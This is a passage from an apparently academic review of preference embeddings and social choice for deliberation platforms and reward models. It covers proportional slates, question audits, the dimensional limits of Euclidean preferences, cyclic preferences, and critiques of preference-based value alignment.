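A preference space could replace many of the discriminative queries with distance calculations. Fish and colleagues already use something like a crude space. They summarise the opinions in fifty items, infer whether each participant agrees with each item, and cluster participants by the results. Blair and colleagues propose using a learned space to find groups that deserve a statement, to guide the model as it writes, and to measure how well the finished statement suits its group. The model would still have to write the statement. A point halfway between two camps may correspond to a sensible compromise, or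 to a sentence so vague that neither camp objects.

### What a slate shows about a population

Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with a group of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. A slate with two statements of equal length, one for each side, satisfies ordinary justified representation, which lacks the matching step. They call such a slate potentially "highly misleading" because it gives both opinions the same space. The balanced version gives nine-tenths of the length to the majority's opinion.

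The one-for-each-side slate resembles Overton pluralism, which presents every reasonable answer without showing how common each one is. The balanced slate is closer to distributional pluralism. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) makes a related distinction between proportional slates and slates chosen for coverage, which is the number of participants who approve of at least one statement in the slate.

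The length of the slate limits how well it can do either job. In the earlier street example, 50% of residents wanted broad expansion, 30% wanted exemptions and 20% wanted no change. With three statements, a group needs a third of the population to be guaranteed a statement, so only supporters of broad expansion are guaranteed one. With five statements, a group needs 20%. Balance then guarantees two statements for broad expansion, one for exemptions and one for no change. The fifth must represent the remaining 10% from each of the two larger groups.

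Choosing the slate size k therefore also decides how large a minority must be to be guaranteed a place. Group size is a poor test of which answers are reasonable in the Overton sense. A slate of five might omit an answer that is well supported by evidence but held by only 5% of people, and it could include a popular falsehood.

Platforms can also add a representation rule to an existing ranking. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) selects the set of comments that scores highest on a quality such as civility, among the sets that satisfy justified representation. On Remesh comments about campus protests, the rule made the selection much more representative without lowering other measures of conversational quality. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests this result is likely when opinions fall into a few groups.

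### A region of agreement

A slate of statements can serve a minority without requiring people to agree with each other. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) contrasts this with the search for a single statement that most people can accept. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) look for a range of acceptable positions. They assume that embeddings can place statements on one axis, and that each person approves of everything within some interval on it. A statement's score is its approvals minus its disapprovals, and the consensus region is the interval with the highest total score.

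Suppose ten people vote on five statements, which receive 3, 7, 4, 9 and 2 approvals in order along the axis. The scores are −4, +4, −2, +8 and −6. The best interval runs from the second statement to the fourth, with a total score of 10. It includes the third statement, which most people reject, because leaving it out would split the interval in two.

Every submitted statement counts, so the parts of the axis that people write about most have the most weight. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues intend this to measure salience. A truism matters less than agreement on a question under debate. Counting every statement also means that a few people can shift the region by submitting many. Because the objective adds up votes, it can leave a minority unrepresented, as k-median does. If the six people in the first example approve only of statements near their own positions, the region covers 0 and leaves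 out 9.

The method is guaranteed to find nearly the best region if the random sample of statements is large enough. With 100 voters and the precision used in the experiments, the formula for the guaranteed sample size requires more than 100 billion statements, but the simulations usually needed far fewer than 140,000. With a sample of 100,000 statements, finding the two ends of each voter's interval took slightly more than 30 well-chosen questions per person.

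All the voters were synthetic, and each was designed to have a single unbroken interval. Real opinion may not fit on one axis. For example, the main axis of Polis's Uber map accounted for less than half of the variation in votes.

### Auditing a slate of questions

In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) use embeddings to check slates of questions that people have already chosen. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and proposes questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. De and colleagues measure a participant's utility for a question by its cosine similarity to the participant's own question. The participant's utility for a slate is their utility for the question in it that is most similar to their own.

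The audit looks for the largest group with a shared grievance: one proposed question would give every member more than some level of utility, and the slate gives each of them no more than that level. If the group has c members, the slate's score is

α = c / (n/k),

and any score below 1 satisfies justified representation. In one session on American democratic reform there were 57 questions for eight places, so a group of eight would have been large enough to claim one. The largest group with a grievance about the moderator's slate had six members, for a score of 0.84.

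The moderators' slates failed in six of the 12 sessions. The worst, from a forum on AI chatbots, scored 2.23, meaning that about 60 of 293 participants shared a grievance when 27 would have been enough for the slate to fail. An optimisation program that picked from the participants' own questions scored between 0.24 and 0.53, but it was optimising the same measure that the audit uses. Slates written by GPT-4o, which are a fairer comparison, scored better on average than the moderator's slate in ten of the 12 sessions but still failed in three.

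These scores use standard encoders, which often confuse opposite opinions. That matters less for questions than for opinions, because a supporter and an opponent of ranked-choice voting may both want to know how well it has worked elsewhere. De and colleagues found that their encoders separated duplicate questions from non-duplicates well on pairs from the website Quora. But near-duplicates are the easiest case, and the audit also depends on predicting which of two different questions a participant would rather hear answered. They acknowledge that they could not check this with the participants themselves.

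### Do people in the same cluster agree?

Methods that assign statements to groups need the groups to reflect real differences in what people approve of. Blair and colleagues tested this on the three Remesh discussions. They represented each participant by the average embedding of their own comments, divided participants into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters, and compared participants' approval rates for comments from their own cluster and from other clusters. The table gives the difference in percentage points for the untuned encoder, the tuned encoder and the projection learned from votes.

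| Topic | Space | 3 clusters | 5 clusters | 8 clusters | 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | Untuned | 9.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| | Tuned | 11.1 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| | Projection | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | Untuned | 2.4 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| | Tuned | 5.8 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| | Projection | 10.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Right to assemble | Untuned | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
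| | Tuned | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| | Projection | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The average difference is 5.6 points in the untuned space, 6.7 in the tuned space and 6.6 after projection. Random clusters give at most half a point. Popularity affects this difference less than it affects triplet accuracy, because a comment that everyone likes gets more approval both inside and outside its author's cluster.

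The clusters are loose, though. Someone who approves of 60% of comments from other clusters would approve of about 67% of those from their own. A statement that fits the centre of such a cluster could easily fail to represent many of its members.

Tuning helps in 10 of the 12 comparisons between results with the same topic and number of clusters. The average gain is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.8. This interval is probably too narrow because the 12 comparisons reuse the same three discussions. The projection's gain is less certain. Blair and colleagues call it significant in their main text, but their appendix gives an interval from −1.3 to 3.1.

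Most of that uncertainty comes from the discussion of foreign intervention, where the projection does very well with three or five clusters but fails with eight or ten. The projection was trained on votes from the same discussion, so the failure is surprising, and its cause is unclear. A platform that wanted eight or ten statements on that topic would have based them on groups whose members had almost nothing in common. Platforms should compare the approval rates before using the clusters.

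### Why one person's distance may not equal another's

Triplet accuracy doesn't compare distances between people. A method that adds up people's distances or finds the largest must also assume that a distance of 9 is equally bad for everyone.

Suppose the two people at 9 on the line care three times as much about each unit of distance as the four at 0. Each person still ranks all statements in the same order as before, so triplet accuracy doesn't change. But a statement at 0 now has a total weighted distance of 2 × 3 × 9 = 54 and one at 9 has a total of 4 × 9 = 36, so the k-median choice moves from 0 to 9. The k-center choice moves from 4.5 to 6.75. A difference like this could arise in the street example, where closing a road may slightly please most residents but leave a few unable to reach their homes by car.

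Proportional fairness, as defined above, still holds after this change because each member of a group compares only their own distances. Generative social choice instead uses a guarantee with a utility level θ that is the same for every member. Boehmer and colleagues explain that without a shared level, a slate that satisfies everyone's claims may not exist, and finding out whether one does is computationally hard. The guarantee is achievable partly because it assumes that people's utilities are comparable.

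The question audit makes the same assumption. Suppose two participants are enough to claim a place on the slate. Ana's question has a similarity of 0.6 to a rejected question and 0.5 to the closest one on the slate, while Ben's has similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. Both would prefer the rejected question, but the audit finds a shared grievance only if a single similarity level separates the rejected question from the slate for both of them. That level would have to be below Ana's 0.6 and above Ben's 0.7, which is impossible. If Ben had phrased his question differently and its similarities were 0.65 and 0.5, the audit would find a shared grievance, even though his preference is the same.

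Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether absolute distances are calibrated, and that utility is hard to verify because nobody can observe it directly. They point out that Bradley-Terry training separates statements more widely when preferences are stronger. With agree and disagree votes, though, the model learns only from how consistently people with similar opinions choose. If these people all slightly prefer one statement, their votes are the same as if they all strongly preferred it.

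The surveys provide some evidence because participants rated statements from 0 to 6. Blair and colleagues pooled each survey's ratings and calculated their rank correlation with cosine similarity, excluding anything a participant had written about the statement being rated.

| Survey | Ratings | Untuned | Tuned | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 500 | 0.436 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
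| Abortion, second survey | 1,000 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.721 |
| Chatbot personalization | 1,100 | 0.254 | 0.385 | 0.331 |

Both methods improve on the untuned encoder in every survey, although the projection does worse than the tuned encoder in the survey on chatbots. The projection also has an advantage in this comparison because the 500 ratings in the first survey, five from each of the 100 participants, include some from the people whose ratings trained it.

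Because the ratings are pooled across people, these correlations would be lower if distances were on very different scales for different people. The increase is therefore weak evidence that distances are comparable between people, but it could also come from better rankings within each person, or from popularity. A rating of 6 from one person also may not mean the same as a 6 from another. Asking participants what they would give up to have one statement adopted instead of another would test more directly how much they care, though the answers would depend on what each person has to give up.

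### The case against inferring a collective will

Even if distances were perfectly comparable, we would still have to choose a criterion. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will is indeterminate, so no procedure can discover it. In one of their examples, four voters rank three options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a wins if only first choices count, but b wins by 9 points to 8 if an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second. Similarly, the point that best represents the six people on the line is 0 under k-median and 4.5 under k-center.

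People also express different preferences depending on which options they see and whether others will know their answer. Revel and Pénigaud therefore think a computed summary of opinion can reasonably represent a public, whose members may accept or dispute it, but cannot measure what the public wants. They see value in tools that reveal unexpected common ground or help people reconsider their views, but oppose using their output to make binding decisions.

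Revel and Pénigaud accept that elections also depend on a voting rule, but argue that voters can see how a ballot counts and know that everyone's counts equally. When a language model converts a paragraph into a utility, the paragraph's author can't check either point, and so can't give informed consent to the result. People also can't hold the model responsible for its decision, as they could an elected official. And people who defer to a system because it seems to know best give up part of their standing as equal citizens.

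The argument about transparency is weaker against some methods than others. Anyone could rerun a published k-median calculation, and a projection is only a small table of weights. But participants would still have to trust the encoder that turned their words into 768 numbers, with no simple way to check whether it placed those words correctly. The argument about responsibility applies however simple the calculation is, unless a person or an elected body makes the final decision and answers for it.

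Blair and colleagues accept the same limit for their own spaces. They think such a space can help people make sense of a debate and bring out diverse views, but should not be treated as a perfect record of anyone's considered judgement or used to make binding decisions. A platform could respect that limit by showing participants the draft slate and asking which statement, if any, represents their views. If most of the people matched to a statement chose a different one or none, the organisers would know that the space had misplaced them and could rewrite the slate before anyone relied on it.

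## What one space cannot represent about people's values

Both the projection learned from votes and reward models such as PAL represent each person as a point, on the assumption that people agree most with whatever is nearest to them. This assumption rules out some combinations of opinions before training begins.

### Counting the rankings that fit

Suppose three statements are on a line, with A at 0, B at 4 and C at 10. Each person also has a position on the line and prefers the closer of any two statements, so preference switches at the midpoint. The midpoints are 2 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, and they divide the line into four intervals.

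| Ideal point | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 to 5 | B, A, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A |
| Above 7 | C, B, A |

Three statements can be ranked in six ways, and the two missing rankings both put B last. Moving the statements changes the lengths of the stretches but never adds a fifth stretch.

In a plane, the boundary between preferring A and preferring B is the straight line of points equally far from both. Four statements form six pairs and so give six boundaries, and six lines can divide a plane into at most 22 regions. But the three boundaries for any three statements meet at a single point, because anyone equally far from A and B, and from B and C, is also equally far from A and C. Each of these meeting points reduces the maximum by one region. Four statements contain four sets of three, so at most 18 regions remain. Each region corresponds to one ranking, so at least six of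 the 24 possible rankings cannot be represented in the plane. *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) explains the general formula, which dates from 1977. The formula gives a maximum of 916 rankings for ten statements in a plane, out of 3.6 million possible rankings.

### How many dimensions are enough

With enough dimensions, every ranking fits. *Euclidean preferences* (Bogomolnaia and Laslier, working paper 2004, journal article 2007) proves that any set of rankings of A statements by I people fits in

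min(I, A − 1)

dimensions, which is the number of people or one less than the number of statements, whichever is smaller. Some sets need all of these dimensions if rankings can contain ties and tied statements must be equally far from the person. Without ties, as Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) note in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, one dimension fewer is sometimes enough. For example, *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (2022) reports that three people's rankings always fit in a plane if there are at most seven statements, but may not if there are eight.

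The failure with eight statements could easily arise in politics. Suppose there are three residents. One statement is "Leave the streets as they are" and the other seven are proposals, one for each coalition of one, two or three residents. Each proposal beats the status quo only for the members of its coalition. In a plane, a straight line would have to separate each coalition from the status quo and from the residents outside it. But no arrangement of the four points, three for the residents and one for the status quo, allows every such separation. If one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

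In *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2023) tested real rankings from PrefLib, a library of preference data, and proved that 91.5% of the sets of complete rankings do not fit in a plane. In *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of sets that remained undecided, meaning not yet shown either to fit or not to fit, from 343 to 60. They found that the coalition pattern and one other simple test rule out most of the sets that do not fit.

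A whole set fails if even one voter does not fit, so the share of voters who fit is more informative. Escoffier and colleagues' best maps fitted 87.4% of voters with five candidates, 58.1% with six and 60.1% with seven. These figures may understate how well a map can represent voters, because better maps may exist and a ranking counts as a failure even if only one pair is out of order. But the problem also arises without complete rankings. Henry and Mourifié, in *Euclidean revealed preferences*, tested whether Americans vote for the nearest candidate and strongly rejected the model in all three national elections they examined.

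Text embeddings usually have far more than two dimensions, but some sets of rankings would not fit even in the 20 dimensions of Blair and colleagues' projection. For example, if 22 people ranked 22 statements in the same circular order, each starting from a different statement, their rankings would need 21 dimensions. Thorburn and colleagues show that if all rankings were equally likely, even the best model with too few dimensions could in some cases misorder at least 7% of the pairs in a new person's ranking. But real opinions are far from random, and adding dimensions did not make Blair and colleagues' projection more accurate, so a lack of dimensions probably explains few of its errors.

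### Positions that depend on the text

The theorem lets us choose every position after seeing the rankings. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) describes a simple way to do this. Each person gets their own axis and a position far out along it, and each statement's coordinate on that axis is the negative of the rank that person gives it.

Suppose one resident ranks three statements in the order A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B. We can place the residents at (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the statements at A (−1, −2), B (−2, −3) and C (−3, −1). The squared distances to A, B and C are then 125, 153 and 170 from the first resident, and 145, 173 and 130 from the second. If closer statements rank higher, these distances reproduce both rankings, but we chose the positions without using the meaning of the statements. The same method would work for three strings of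 random letters, and it can't place a fourth statement until both residents have ranked it.

A learned space can place a new statement because the position depends on the text, but this also limits where the statement can go. Consider a compromise, "Close the high street on alternate days", and suppose that its embedding m is exactly halfway between x, "Close the high street", and y, "Keep the high street open". For a person at u,

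‖u − m‖² = (‖u − x‖² + ‖u − y‖²)/2 − ‖x − y‖²/4.

If a compromise is embedded halfway between two alternatives, it is always nearer to a person than the farther alternative is, so nobody in the space can rank it last. But a shopkeeper might accept either a closed street or an open one, and think that alternating between them is the worst option because customers would never know which day it was. Adding dimensions to the projection wouldn't help, since a linear map keeps midpoints at midpoints. Real embeddings are unlikely to be exactly halfway, and a projection can magnify the small difference that sets the compromise apart, but it needs votes from people like the shopkeeper to learn that this difference matters.

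A person's text also determines their position in the space. Two residents who write the same sentence get the same ideal point, and therefore the same predicted ranking of every statement, however many dimensions the space has.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Some preferences cannot be represented by distance from a fixed ideal point, however many dimensions the space has. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first two preferences require A to be nearer to the ideal point than B, and B nearer than C. A must then be nearer than C, which contradicts the third preference. An ordinary reward model can't represent this cycle either, because it gives each response a single score.

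Such a cycle can come from a sensible rule. Three street schemes might cost £3 million, £2 million and £1 million, with the more expensive ones achieving more. When comparing two schemes, a councillor chooses the one that achieves more if their costs differ by £1 million or less, and the cheaper one otherwise. She therefore prefers the £3 million scheme to the £2 million one and the £2 million scheme to the £1 million one, but the £1 million scheme to the £3 million one.

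The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, can represent cycles. It also uses what the paper calls "preference embeddings", but these work differently from the embeddings in a preference space. The model has no point for a person, and it gives each response to a prompt a vector v. In two dimensions, the score of response i against response j is

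s(i over j) = vᵢ₁vⱼ₂ − vᵢ₂vⱼ₁,

and the probability that i wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from i anticlockwise to j. Response i is therefore the favourite whenever j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, each is 120° from the next and beats it with a score of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. Nearness here means that two responses are evenly matched, not that anyone agrees with them.

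If every response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its ordinary reward, the score for response i over response j is rᵢ − rⱼ, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With more pairs of dimensions, the vectors can represent any pattern of wins and losses among a fixed set of responses. Computing them still takes only one pass per response, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

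Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four artificial datasets containing cycles, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. It got 100% of comparisons right, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got between 50.0% and 62.9%. They liken the reward model's results to guessing, but a fixed ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. If the three were equally common, the highest possible score would be 66.7%, and three of the four results are close to that. The datasets also come from UltraFeedback, a collection of ratings by AI models, so the results show that the General Preference Model can learn a cycle, but not that people's preferences contain many.

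On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. These gains may come from the extra dimensions making the model more flexible. They are unlikely to come from representing cycles, since RewardBench mostly compares one good response with one bad one for each prompt.

In all 12 comparisons, language models trained on its scores beat GPT-4-turbo's responses more often than models trained on Bradley-Terry rewards did. But they also wrote longer responses, and after a correction for length they did worse than the Bradley-Terry models in 10 of the 12.

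Cycles in one person's preferences matter only when people compare options directly, as they do in reward modelling and in half of the votes on Remesh. Votes or ratings on one option at a time can't record them. If someone accepts A and rejects B, or rates them 5 and 2 out of 6, A ranks above B and no cycle is possible.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's are consistent. If three people rank three statements ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Three ideal points in a plane represent these people perfectly. The General Preference Model can represent the majority's choices, which a single reward model can't, but it doesn't record who holds which view. Representing the cycle also doesn't settle which statement to choose, because each one beats one rival and loses to the other.

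### Preferences and values

A space that predicted every vote might still not represent people's values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach to alignment, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of values and aims to satisfy those preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences leaves out much of what matters.

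Suppose a city proposes to charge drivers who enter the centre. One resident rejects the charge because she wants no restrictions on cars. Another rejects it because he wants a ban and thinks a charge would let the rich keep driving. An ideal-point model can represent this disagreement by placing the charge between them, if they have voted on other statements or explained their reasons.

People who agree for different reasons are harder to tell apart. Two residents may both support closing a street, one for cleaner air and the other to give children a safe place to play. They could vote the same way on every statement until someone proposes to let electric cars back in. Their written opinions may mention these reasons, and the encoder may capture the difference. But the projection's training gives weight only to differences that help predict existing votes, so the projection may discard this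 one.

Philosophers distinguish "thin" concepts such as good and bad from "thick" ones such as cruel and honest, which describe something as well as judge it. A distance is thin because it measures how much a person likes a statement but not why. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews proposals to align AI systems with thick descriptions of values that include a justification. Without a justification, a system can't distinguish a considered preference from one caused by addiction or manipulation.

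Distances also make every pair of statements comparable. If two statements are equally far away, the model predicts a 50% chance of choosing each, and moving one slightly nearer makes it the more likely choice. But someone torn between a plan that protects privacy and one that prevents crime might still be unable to choose after a small improvement to one of them, which suggests that she never considered them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that allow for incomplete preferences, for example by giving an option a range of utilities instead of a single number.

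Choices are imperfect evidence even of preferences. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human choice, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in utility multiplied by β. Choices reveal only the product of β and U, so a careful person with mild preferences can produce the same data as a careless person with strong ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people depart from such models systematically, for example by responding to how a question is framed. Li cites experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

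One person's ranking can also change with context or reflection. A resident may rank street plans differently when she is late for work than when she is walking her children to school. A single ideal point fitted to both sets of answers may represent a position she never holds. PAL's Model B allows a different ideal point for each prompt, so it can represent preferences that vary by subject, but not a change of mind about the same question. Developers couldn't determine which of the resident's rankings to respect by collecting more data, because that depends on what she ought to get from the system.

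Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, the standard for a system that summarises a consultation might require it to report minority views accurately, even if most readers would prefer a summary without them.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a substitute. They drew the sample from papers that cite four well-known works, all about training on human feedback or closely related methods, so the finding is better evidence about that branch of research than about alignment as a whole.

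The best reply to these criticisms is the practical one that votes are easier to check and compare than descriptions of people's values. Anyone can check whether a resident rejected a statement, whereas a claim that she values autonomy is an interpretation she may dispute. When thousands of people vote on the same statements, their answers can be compared more directly than thousands of separate conversations about values. A description of someone's values also needs testing, and the obvious test is to ask whether the person accepts it, which is another vote. Li acknowledges that participatory methods depend on a community having the time and institutions to articulate its values, so relying on these methods could worsen existing inequalities.

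The reply is stronger for deliberation platforms than for reward models. People on Polis can vote on reasons as well as policies, and a statement such as "Children should be able to play outside their own front doors" expresses a value directly. A choice between two chatbot responses might reflect a value, or it might reflect the responses' length or tone. The reply also only justifies using votes as evidence, not as the final standard for what a system should do.

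### Who and what the data leave out

The people who vote may also be unrepresentative. The data leave out everyone who never takes part and many who take part only a little. Polis leaves people with only a few votes off its map, and Blair and colleagues' accuracy figures for Polis exclude anyone who wrote no comment or hardly voted. More votes from active participants would not fill this gap if quieter people hold different views. A better test would be to recruit a random sample of residents, including some who had ignored the consultation, and check the predictions against their votes.

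Good averages can also hide poor predictions for some groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts correctly that half the population will choose A. Similarly, an average triplet accuracy of 77.6% could mean 82% for nine-tenths of participants and 38%, well below guessing, for the rest.

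Lee and colleagues' belief space made less accurate predictions for people with few earlier votes or scattered beliefs, but its accuracy did not differ significantly by party, religion or gender. That is reassuring, but the evidence comes only from a mostly American site whose users enjoy debating. The average accuracies of the tuned encoder and the projection don't show whether either works equally well across ethnic groups, languages or countries.

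In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. They estimate that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. A model trained mostly on one group's ratings would learn that group's standards for toxicity and emotional awareness.

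These results concern how groups differ in their ratings, not how accurately a model predicts each group's ratings. Group labels are also a poor substitute for individual data, because members of the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group and found values of only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

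The range of responses people judge can also be too narrow. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' responses varied much less than the people's preferences. If every candidate response reflects similar values, someone with different values can only choose the least bad one, and a reward model will place that person too close to those responses.

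A multilingual encoder could put a statement and its translation at the same point even if different kinds of people endorse each one. Supporters of "stronger unions" in Sweden, for example, may hold different beliefs on other issues than supporters in the United States. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language and values as interchangeable. Their survey found 29 studies that specify both a kind of pluralism and a population to test it on, but none tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a particular country or subgroup.

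Finally, most of these spaces treat opinions as fixed. If a Debate.org user votes ten times on one side of an issue, changes his mind and votes five times on the other, the average of his beliefs will probably still put him on his old side. The problem is more serious in deliberation, which is partly meant to give people reasons to reconsider. Votes from before and after someone reads a persuasive argument go into the same table, and a model may treat the change as inconsistency. Platforms could ask some participants to vote again on the same statements at the end of a discussion, to measure how far they had moved and whether predictions from their earlier votes were still accurate.
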